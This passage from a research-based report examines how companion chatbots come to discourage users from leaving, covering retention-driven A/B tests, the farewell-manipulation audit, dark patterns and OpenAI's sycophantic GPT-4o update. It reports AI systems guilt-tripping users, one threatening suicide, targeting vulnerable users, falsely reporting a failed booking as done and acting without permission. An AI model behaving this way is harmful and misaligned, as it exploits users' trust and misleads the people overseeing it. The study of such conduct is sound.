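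The failed version, the twelfth, beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on user conversations, but real users chatted 2.9% less. The model had learned to satisfy the reward model instead of the users, and the team afterwards treated any score above 65% as a warning. The live test revealed this error because engagement fell, so it could not have revealed an error that raised engagement and harmed users. Meta did run separate safety checks, but the main response measures that Nie and colleagues list cover such things as length, emojis, preachiness and needless refusals, and none covers dependence.

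### Personas, memory and notifications

A company can also change what a companion says without retraining the model. Before the model answers, the app can give it text that the user doesn't see, containing the character's description, facts from earlier chats and instructions from the company. For example, a user might mention a job interview on Monday and then not open the app again. On Wednesday, the app could tell the model about the interview and instruct it to write a short, friendly opening message. The user would then receive "How did the interview go?" as a notification. Many users would welcome this, but the app would have sent it because the user had been away for two days, and it might send another on Friday.

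Meta tested such messages for characters that users make in its AI Studio, according to documents Business Insider obtained. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes guidelines from a data-labeling firm on the project, which said the messages would help "improve re-engagement and user retention". The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention* adds that the messages had strict limits.

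A chatbot's memory of past conversations may affect attachment less than one would expect. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some of the chatbots, chosen at random, had access to the person's earlier conversations. People noticed the difference, rating the chatbot's memory at 83.6 out of 100 with access and 33.0 without, but access had little effect on how much they liked the chatbot or how attached they became. Because the participants were following a schedule, the trial couldn't show whether a remembered detail would bring back someone who had stopped using the chatbot.

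### Trying versions on live users

An A/B test gives different versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. A company can use one to evaluate a newly trained model, a new notification or a single changed line in the companion's instructions, so an A/B test can come at the end of any of the other routes.

*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes how Slingshot AI uses AI agents to revise the instructions for Ash, its chatbot for mental health support. The agents study recent conversations, look for patterns associated with users coming back, and write up to three new sets of instructions. After clinicians review these, the company tries them on users for about 48 hours. It excludes any that do worse on safety or sycophancy and keeps whichever has the highest next-day retention. If none beats the current instructions, it keeps those.

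Eight rounds raised next-day retention by an estimated 13.2%. The raw figure was 29.4%, but Zhu and colleagues lowered it because a company that always picks the winner of a noisy contest will often pick a lucky one. Only two rounds produced a winner whose advantage was convincing on its own, but the gains added up even though most were too small to be sure of at the time.

Zhu and colleagues would rather have measured symptoms. They chose retention because the app records it automatically, whereas depression questionnaires are a burden and many people don't fill them in. They also cite a study in which Ash users who engaged more improved more. Using Ash may have helped them, or people who are getting better or feel that the app suits them may keep using it. An ordinary companion company has the same practical reason to rely on retention. Next-day figures are available within two days, while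 over-attachment may take months to develop, and somebody then has to ask about it to find it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A companion app says "Goodnight, talk soon!" when a user leaves. A designer who wants a warmer goodbye writes version B, in which the companion says, "Already? I was hoping you'd stay a little longer." For 98% of users, the change makes little difference, and for simplicity, none of them are over-attached under either version. The other 2% are vulnerable, perhaps because they are very lonely, and some of them are already over-attached.

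| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Daily return, 98% of users | 40% | 41% |
| Daily return, vulnerable 2% | 60% | 90% |
| Daily return, all users | 40.4% | 41.98% |
| Over-attached, vulnerable 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Over-attached, per 10,000 users | 20 | 60 |

The overall return rate rises by 1.58 percentage points. The vulnerable group makes up only 2% of users but accounts for 0.6 of those points, or 38% of the gain. With 10,000 users on each version, a rise of 1.58 points passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the vulnerable users had kept returning at 60%, the rise would have been 0.98 points, which could easily be due to chance, and the company might have dropped version B.

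The company's rule for choosing a version can be written as

R(v) = s₁r₁(v) + s₂r₂(v)

where v is the version, s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' shares of all users, and r₁ and r₂ are their return rates. The company releases the version with the highest R. A rule that also took account of harm would use a different score:

S(v) = R(v) − λH(v)

H is the share of users who are over-attached, and λ is the weight the company puts on that harm. Choosing by retention alone means setting λ to zero. If version B left all 200 vulnerable users per 10,000 over-attached instead of 60, with the same return rates, R would not change and the company would still release it.

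B loses once λ × 0.4 points exceeds 1.58 points, or when λ is greater than 3.95. The company would therefore reject B if it considered one more over-attached user worse than losing about four daily users. Many managers would agree with that judgment if asked, but nobody can ask them without an estimate of H.

A rule that gives harm zero weight still selects against some harms and for others, depending on how they affect retention (R). Insults drive users away and lower R, so the company drops a version that insults people even if it never measures hurt feelings. Harms that bring users back raise R, so versions that cause them tend to stay.

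Slingshot's rule is better than this one, because a version that does worse on safety or sycophancy can't win, however many users return. But version B might pass both checks, since a wistful goodbye is neither dangerous nor especially flattering. A clinician who read the instructions might well object to it, and that review may be the stronger protection. The company could instead measure H. If all 10,000 users on each version answered a questionnaire, the difference between 20 and 60 over-attached users would be unmistakable. If only 5% answered, the company would expect one over-attached user in the first group and three in the second, which is too small a difference to learn anything from.

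### When the model can tell users apart

In the worked example, everyone who gets version B hears the same goodbye, so a plea can fail by annoying the larger group. If it cut that group's return rate from 40% to 39%, version B's overall return would fall to 40.02%, below version A's. But a model that pleaded only with the vulnerable 2% would bring overall return to 41%, higher than either version.

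Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that training can produce this kind of targeting. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used four settings: therapy-like conversations, booking a trip, advice on risky choices, and political questions. In the booking setting, the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say the booking had succeeded, because users gave worse ratings when they were told about the error.

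The therapy setting is the closest to companion AI. At first, every simulated user wanted approval for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs, and gave a thumbs-up when they got it. The model learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then made most users sensible and left a small minority who rewarded bad advice. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

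The attempted remedies worked only in part. Adding standard safety examples did little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped more, but in the booking setting it taught the model to talk users out of the trip instead of lying about it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the harmful models, and showed none when 2% of users were vulnerable.

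Williams and colleagues built their simulated users to reward bad conduct, and real users might behave differently. The users' descriptions also made the vulnerable ones fairly easy to spot, though the model still targeted them when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible. The experiments show that a small model can learn to treat a few people badly without being told to, if those people reward it, but not whether lonely users of a real companion reward clinging in this way. In Meta's experiment with hearts, the reward encouraged goodbyes.

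### Other causes of clinging

A companion might cling to a user for reasons that have little to do with retention. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists high attachment anxiety, roughly a constant fear of abandonment, as one trait companions can have. The possible causes it gives for such traits include engagement objectives, commercial incentives, training data, design that makes a character believable, and serving a user's immediate wishes over what the user wants on reflection. The paper presents these links as hypotheses for others to test.

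One rival cause is that people like agreement and warmth, even when nobody pays them to keep users coming back. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched a user's views. It adds that working conditions can push many raters in the same direction, so checking whether they agree with each other won't reveal the bias. Shapira and colleagues trace the same bias from the raters' choices into the reward model and then into the trained model.

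Real users' ratings show something similar. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgments that weren't their own, or actions they might regret. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least moderate potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't reliably score them lower either. A company that trains a companion on sincere user ratings could therefore make it encourage dependence, even if the company never looks at retention data.

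The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that the timing of ratings matters. They adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, for example by expressing feelings and showing personal interest. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the more distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future, and their mental health and social lives were no better after the month. Most training relies on ratings of single conversations, which are more like the ratings from the first session.

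Training data is another possible cause. Language models learn from stories in which lovers beg each other not to go, and companion companies may add more of them. Chai gave its chatbot extra training on novels because ordinary conversational data had produced bland replies. An uneventful goodbye makes for a dull chapter, so a model trained on fiction may well treat a user's goodbye as a chance for drama.

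Some users also ask for possessive characters. Over the course of training, the share of replies in which Meta's characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, so the newer model will play a jealous boyfriend more faithfully if a user creates one. Sharma and colleagues found people who called Claude "Master" and asked it to command or punish them. An adult who wants this for an evening's role-play has got what they asked for. The same request is more worrying from someone who can no longer stop, and the two may look alike in the chat log.

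### Telling the causes apart

Han and colleagues' experiment is a good model for testing whether an engagement reward causes clinging, because it changed only the weight on a reward in training. A researcher could do the same with a reward for continued chatting, then have each version respond to thousands of identical goodbyes. If pleas to stay become more common as the weight increases, the reward is causing at least some of them. If a version with no weight on engagement pleads just as often, the cause must be something else.

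Further comparisons could narrow down the cause. If the model pleads before any reward training, the habit probably came from its training data. If it pleads only when the character's description calls for jealousy, the user or whoever wrote the character is responsible. Raters' tastes are harder to separate from a retention target, since both may favor warmth. Replacing ratings of a first conversation with ratings from people who had used the companion for a month could help. Kirk and colleagues' results suggest that relationship-seeking replies would lose much of their advantage in these later ratings. A retention target might still favor such replies, because users remained attached and still wanted more companionship.

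Comparing whole apps is easier but less conclusive. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) audited farewells and found manipulative messages in some companion apps but none in one called Flourish. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) took this as a sign that such messages are a design choice. Flourish does show that a companion can do without them. But two apps can differ in their model, users and characters as well as in how they earn money, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

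The causes can also work together. Novels, raters and users' requests all give the model behaviors that selection by retention can then keep or remove. A plea that began as an imitation of a romance novel may survive because users who heard it came back. The novel would explain how the plea got into the model, but not why it was still there after five rounds of testing.

*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that whether a company intended such behavior matters less than whether it recognized the risk as foreseeable and acted to reduce it. Intention would still affect how much blame the staff deserve. The company's record of the versions it rejected would be the most useful evidence of whether commercial pressure kept a behavior in place. If the company tried a companion that said goodnight without pleading, saw that retention was lower and went back to the pleading version, then it kept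 the plea because of retention, whatever first produced it.

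## Do commercial companions discourage users from leaving?

A user who says goodbye clearly wants to leave, so a reply that works against that wish is easy to recognize. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues sent goodbyes to six popular companion apps, and five of them sometimes tried to keep the user from leaving. Their 2025 working paper, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, describes this audit and three experiments on how people respond to such replies.

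Because people can just close an app, the researchers first checked whether users say goodbye. They searched for 60 common farewell phrases in conversations with three chatbots. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations with Flourish, a wellness app, 11.8% of conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness, and 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, a much older chatbot. The share rose with the length of the conversation and in some cases passed half. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas says that the maker of an app that earns money from engagement will be tempted to use a goodbye as a signal to delay the user.

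### Two hundred goodbyes to each app

In the audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app, with a new account or a fresh conversation each time. No real users took part, although the paper's abstract mentions "1,200 real farewells".

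| App | Manipulative replies | Ads | Paid extras | Characters | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes | Many | App |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes | Many | App |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes | One | App |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes | Many | App |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes | Many | Programming interface |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No | One | Programming interface |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4%, or 31.2% with Flourish included. Futurism's *Dark Pattern Trap* reported 43% in October 2025, but the current version of the working paper gives 37.4%.

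Two of the authors read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

- Premature exit (34% of manipulative replies) makes users feel they are leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?"
- Emotional neglect (21%) implies that leaving will hurt the companion, as in "Please don't leave, I need you!"
- Emotional pressure to respond (20%) demands an answer, as in "Why? Are you going somewhere?"
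- Fear of missing out (16%) hints at a reward for staying, such as a selfie the companion has just taken.
- Coercive restraint (13%) implies that the user needs permission to go. In one reply, the companion grabs the user by the arm.
- Ignoring the goodbye (3%) means carrying on as if the user hadn't said it.

The percentages add up to more than 100, so some replies must have counted under two tactics. The two readers agreed almost perfectly, but their definition of manipulation is still open to question. A polite host might say "You're leaving already?", and few guests would call it manipulation. Even excluding premature exit, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the first five apps, about a quarter, used some other tactic.

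The audit does not show how often real users get these replies. If users say goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, as in the three sets of chats above, and 37.4% of those goodbyes get a manipulative reply, users would get one in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. The results also depend on which characters were tested. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users may have written some of them to be possessive. That can't explain all the manipulative replies, because Replika's single companion is supplied by the company and produced them 31% of the time.

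### What people do when a companion objects

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they built on GPT-4. Each participant then chose one of three goodbyes and received one of six replies at random. One reply was a friendly farewell, and the other five used the tactics above, except for ignoring the goodbye. Participants could leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

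The first two columns of figures below come from this experiment. The last two come from a separate experiment, in which people rated an imaginary app on scales from 0 to 100. An asterisk marks a rating that differed reliably from the neutral reply's rating.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages afterwards | Seconds afterwards | Intent to quit | Company liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 58 |
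| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 66* |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70* | 76* |
| Emotional pressure | 1.46 | 55 | 60* | 61 |
| Coercive restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74* | 76* |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 64 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The most effective was fear of missing out, in which Jessie said, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The largest effect was about three more messages and 80 more seconds. The paper describes it as a fourteenfold increase, a ratio that is so large because people who received the neutral reply sent almost nothing.

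Participants then rated how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when the reply arrived. The researchers tested whether each reply changed these feelings and whether people who felt them more strongly chatted more. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out tactic. Under every tactic, angrier participants sent more messages but did not chat for longer, which is consistent with people sending a short retort and leaving. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the effects.

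Because people gave these ratings after they had stayed or left, some may have inferred their feelings from what they did. A second experiment with 1,160 adults partly addresses this concern. Among people who had chatted for 15 minutes, the promise of one more thing raised average curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100 but left enjoyment at about 57. People stayed to find out what the companion would say, and didn't expect to enjoy the conversation any more than the others did.

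The researchers also read 250 conversations in which someone had replied to a manipulative message. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving. Some were blunt ("You can't stop me"), and one reply was just "weirdo...", but 43% were polite. One person offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST" after Jessie had grabbed them by the arm. A company that counts messages would record all of these replies as engagement.

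We can learn little from these experiments about people who have had a companion for months. Guilt may have had no effect because people feel little obligation to a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. The second experiment found no difference between 5 and 15 minutes of earlier chat, but it tested only fear of missing out, which depends on curiosity and doesn't need a relationship.

### How a company can misread its own interest

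In the last experiment, 1,137 adults imagined using an app from a fictional company, Companiona. They read a goodbye and one of the six replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and whether the company should be liable. Intent to quit rose from 46 for the neutral reply to 70 when the companion said it needed the user and 74 when it grabbed the user's arm. Ratings of whether the company deserved to be sued rose from 17 to 31 and 37, respectively. The neutral reply was curt this time ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have put some people off and made the manipulative replies look less bad.

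The reactions of people who read a single exchange with an imaginary app are weak evidence of how attached users would react. A person who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might be touched by its plea to stay. But if even some users react as these readers did, a company could lose money by using a tactic that looks successful in its own data.

Suppose an app charges $10 a month and loses 10% of its subscribers each month, so the average subscriber stays ten months and pays $100. The company then introduces a clingier goodbye that adds a minute to each session but raises monthly losses to 12%. The average subscriber now stays a little over eight months and pays $83. The company can see the longer sessions the next day. But in a test with 1,000 subscribers on each version, it would expect 120 cancellations in the first month with the new goodbye and 100 with the old one,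 a difference that could easily be chance. A manager who had to choose after a week would probably keep the clingy version.

In the Harvard Gazette, De Freitas similarly warns companies about lost users, bad word of mouth and lawsuits. A company that took his advice and watched its cancellations would have good reason to stop its companions from grabbing people, but not to stop them from using fear of missing out, which produced the most extra messages and no measurable rise in intent to quit. Premature exit, the most common tactic in the audit, didn't raise intent to quit either. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), a podcast by Laura Karpas for Tech Policy Press, De Freitas calls tactics that people don't notice "particularly pernicious". A company's long-term interest therefore protects users mainly from the tactics they can recognize and resent.

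### The app that let people go

Flourish was the only app in the audit with no manipulative replies. Because there were none in 200 attempts, its true rate of manipulative replies under those conditions is probably below 1.5%. Its developer is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company legally committed to a public purpose as well as to its shareholders. De Freitas and colleagues included Flourish because they expected a wellness app to be less manipulative.

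This is the closest thing so far to a comparison of companies with different incentives, but Flourish differs from the other apps in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. It has a different legal form and purpose, and at the time it carried no ads and sold no premium add-ons. It also works differently. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the version students used in a six-week trial in fall 2024 ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with instructions that psychologists had written and tested. Its one character, Sunnie, encourages users to do things with other people, such as paying someone a compliment. The company doesn't train the underlying models on its users' data, which removes one way a retention target could change what Sunnie says.

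Any one of these differences might explain the result. A company with ordinary investors could copy Sunnie's instructions, and a public benefit corporation could sell companions that act like jealous boyfriends. Testing Flourish with another 10,000 goodbye messages wouldn't show which difference matters, because all the results would come from the same company. Putting Sunnie's instructions into a commercial app would help, as would auditing an app before and after it introduced advertising.

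The other five apps also show no simple link between incentives and discouraging users from leaving. Of the three with ads, PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of the five, but Chai had the lowest, even though it had been choosing replies for engagement since at least 2023. The researchers accessed Chai and Flourish through a programming interface, so part of the gap between these two and the rest could come from the method if the replies there differ from what people see in the app.

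Flourish also encourages users to return, with badges, streaks for regular use, and opt-in reminders, according to Cachia and colleagues. Students in the trial used it an average of 3.5 days a week, more than the two they had agreed to, and the researchers took this as a sign of its appeal. But a streak can make people open an app they would rather ignore, and an audit of how apps respond to goodbyes would not detect that.

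The audit's lead author, De Freitas, advises and owns shares in Flourish, the app that did best. He and his co-authors disclose these ties in the report on the trial. The ties are not evidence that the coding was wrong, and the team has posted its data and materials for others to check. But a group with no connection to Flourish should repeat the comparison, preferably with several wellness apps.

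### Relationship levels and paid memories

The screens around the chat can also discourage users from leaving. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) examines these screens in Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky, chosen from more than 130 apps for their large numbers of users and customizable companions. In November 2025, one researcher followed a script in each app, signing up, trying the free features, and then buying and cancelling a subscription. The researcher also stayed away for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications would arrive. Two team members independently annotated recordings of the free and paid stages.

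They counted 276 dark patterns, meaning interfaces that benefit the company at the user's expense, whether or not anyone intended it. Of these, 87 hid or distorted information, often about prices, and 100 slanted the user's choices, for example with a large button to subscribe and a tiny X to decline. The other 89 fitted neither group.

Many of these would be familiar from mobile games, but some made use of the relationship itself:

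- Replika, Linky and Paradot have levels that track the user's relationship with a character. Certain actions raise the level, which unlocks features such as greater "intimacy".
- The same three apps give users virtual currency for opening the app each day. Linky hands it out on the screen that sells subscriptions.
- Paradot announced that it was creating memories. When the researcher clicked to see them, it offered a paid upgrade.
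- Replika shows the companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion reacts happily when the user buys something for it.

The researcher also told each companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. Replika's and Linky's companions asked why. HiWaifu's made a slightly guilt-inducing remark, then walked away, and Paradot's sent a picture of its own blank face. Rauh and colleagues point out that these are single messages and can't show how each app usually behaves.

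The counts should be interpreted with similar care. Annotators can find more in an app with more screens, so Replika's larger number of misleading or missing details doesn't mean it is worse than Linky. The annotators sometimes disagreed about the line between marketing and manipulation, most often over the 89 patterns in the mixed group. They also saw only what a new user sees, so the counts don't show whether higher relationship levels bring stronger pressure or only more outfits for the avatar.

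### Leaving after months together

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Six of the relationships had ended. Thirteen participants also shared parts of their chats, so the researchers could read some of what the companions had written.

One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. The farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her. A man who tried to give up Kindroid went back because its companions waved and moved their faces as they talked. When another woman wanted to break up with a possessive character on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself. She told the researchers that the threat frightened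 her even though she knew the character wasn't real, and that she was now scared to try another AI relationship.

More often, companions made it hard to end a conversation or take a break. They ended almost every message with a new question. One man told ChatGPT, which was acting as his girlfriend, that he was tired of studying. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better, and he found himself asking what was worrying it. A woman who used the Chinese app Maoxiang had to swear each morning that she loved her companion. She suspected its unprompted messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat, but still felt it might need her company more than she needed its.

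Her account fits an older idea from the sociologist Sherry Turkle, quoted in Karpas's podcast, that machines can draw on people's urge to nurture whether or not the machines understand anything. Her relationship with her companion had lasted more than a year, which also suggests why guilt had no effect in the experiment with Jessie. But Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online forums and contacted some who had already posted about their relationships. With 16 participants and no comparison group, they can show that these things happen but not how often.

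One woman's AI boyfriend on BIMOBIMO, another companion app, would get angry during arguments and block her, and she had to win him back. The app limited the number of free messages she could send each day. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, and then she had to pay for more. The company profited from these quarrels, but her account doesn't show whether it planned them or just happened to combine a bad-tempered character with a message limit.

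### What outsiders can tell about motives

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions "are designed to hold onto their users", which goes further than their interviews can support. Five of the 16 participants had relationships with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, general assistants not built for romance. Another user created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. Character.AI is still responsible for failing to prevent the threat, but that is different from planning it.

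The audit in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* likewise does not establish whether the pleas come from training, developers' instructions or unplanned side effects, or whether designers know how common they are. Similar conduct appears in models that no companion company has tuned for retention. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten general models companion roles and had simulated users push them toward 13 kinds of harm, including manipulation and control. The models produced the harmful behavior at rates from 3.8% to 43%. GPT-4o mini, one of the two models behind Flourish, did so in 36% of conversations. The pressure was much greater than in the audit, but the result suggests that Flourish behaves well more because of its instructions than because of its model. A company that finds its companion pleading with users to stay can therefore probably reduce the pleading.

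Interface features are better evidence of a company's intentions than a chatbot's pleas for users to stay, which the model might have picked up from romance novels. Someone at Paradot had to decide that users would earn relationship points, and someone at Linky had to put the daily reward on the subscription screen. These choices show that staff were trying to get people to return and pay, as most businesses do. They don't show that staff expected anyone to become over-attached or had seen signs of it.

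Outsiders could learn more by testing whether a companion's behavior changes when the company stands to earn more from a user. A researcher could open 200 free accounts and 200 paid ones on an app like BIMOBIMO, send identical messages, and count the quarrels. If companions quarreled more with free users who were about to run out of messages, the character's bad temper would be a poor explanation. The same method could test whether companions plead more in the week before a subscription renews. Even then, A/B tests might have produced the pattern without anyone at the company asking for quarrels.

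An outside audit can also change what a company knows. Before the summer of 2025, managers at the five apps might not have known how their companions responded when users said goodbye. Since then, the researchers have published a rate for each app by name, and the press has repeated the findings. If any of these companions still sends pleading messages as often as it did, ignorance is a poor explanation.

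## What did companies know, and how did they decide?

An audit can record how a companion replies to a goodbye, but we need internal documents or staff recollections to learn what its makers had read or argued about beforehand. OpenAI is a useful case because both the company and its employees have described how it made several decisions about ChatGPT. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for its 2025 investigation. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

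### An update that users liked

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told a newspaper that this was controversial because his colleagues were used to judging their work by how impressive a demonstration was. By April 2025, daily and weekly return rates had become an important measure.

That month OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many versions, picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those with some users. A version known internally as HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

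HH also had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it feels. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it pushed too hard to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI launched it anyway over two days, starting on Thursday, April 24.

Users complained immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Staff changed the model's hidden instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

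On May 2, OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

### Where the two accounts differ

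| | OpenAI | The New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the A/B test | Users who tried the update seemed to like it | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily (four employees) |
| Testers' objection | Mostly tone and style; some thought it "felt" slightly off | Too eager to continue and too flattering (a member of Model Behavior) |
| Was sycophancy named? | Not explicitly, in hands-on testing | Staff opened a Slack channel about it (three employees) |
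| Reason for launching | Positive signals from users | Performance metrics won out over the vibe check |
| Tests for sycophancy | None in the release process | In development but not ready |

The accounts agree that OpenAI knew some of its testers had doubts and launched the update because the data from users looked good. Only the newspaper reports the return rates. OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure but doesn't report them for this update. Even if the four employees are right, daily return may not have been the reason for choosing HH, since a manager could have chosen it just because users preferred its replies. If users preferred one version but returned more often to another, OpenAI's choice between them would show which measure it cared about more.

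The disagreement about sycophancy matters more for judging the decision. A manager can do little with a tester's report that a model feels off, but much more if a team identifies flattery as the problem, especially as OpenAI had already written a rule against it. Fortune quotes the company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave: "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them". Both accounts could be accurate, because staff may have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it as a test result. The New York Times describes the Slack channel before it describes the launch, but doesn't date the channel.

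OpenAI writes that the testers had picked up on "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics". The measurements did have a blind spot, but the testers noticed the problem and the company overruled them. Its release process made this easy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used tests of other misbehavior, such as deception, more to track progress than to stop a release. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the process. An objection to flattery therefore had no test to support it and no formal power to stop the launch.

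Some staff had also warned about the training method before April. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a post by the blogger ziyunli, quotes a Wall Street Journal report on how OpenAI trained GPT-4o with users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices didn't improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked the model, so engineers kept using the method for later updates, despite some employees' warnings that overusing it could make the model unsafe. Another Journal report, republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, says people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily active users in 2024 and 2025.

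This is stronger evidence against the company than the vibe check, because the warning concerned a cause of the failure and not just a feeling about the result. But the warning comes from unnamed employees, and the quoted passage doesn't show how specific it was. The company could have dismissed a general remark that user ratings can be misleading more easily than a prediction that the next update would flatter people.

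In the post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It has since canceled at least one release on such grounds. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a Journal report that the company canceled a release planned for October 2026 because the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without permission. This is some evidence that OpenAI will keep its promise, but users tend to resent such behavior once they notice it, so the cancellation probably served OpenAI's commercial interest too. HH was a harder test because users liked the behavior that made it a problem.

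### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March. It was better than earlier versions at math, science and coding, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. In its post-mortem, OpenAI describes GG as having "more balanced responses", which fits Altman's remark only if it means more balanced than HH's.

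Going back to GG was reasonable on a Monday morning when hundreds of millions of people were using an embarrassing product, but it is harder to defend as a solution for the following months. GPT-4o remained the default until August, and some people talked to it for many hours a day during the spring and summer. The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. These cases can't show how often the chatbot caused a crisis, and many involved delusions, which are different from over-attachment.

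OpenAI had some warning. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the newspaper that the emails alerted the company to the new behavior. But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, not yet for distress or self-harm. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages among millions.

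OpenAI and MIT published their studies of emotional use in the same month as the emails. According to The New York Times, the safety researchers involved considered encouraging users to take breaks during very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, three employees said. OpenAI didn't act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

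The critics were right that the link between heavy use and poor outcomes was only a correlation. But a reminder to take a break is easy to add and does little harm to someone who doesn't need it, so it requires much less evidence than a daily limit would. OpenAI also launched HH partly because of how a small number of users reacted to it in an A/B test. Different people may have made the two judgments, but the company as a whole required stronger evidence that a product was doing harm than that it was succeeding.

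### The debate about Replika in 2020

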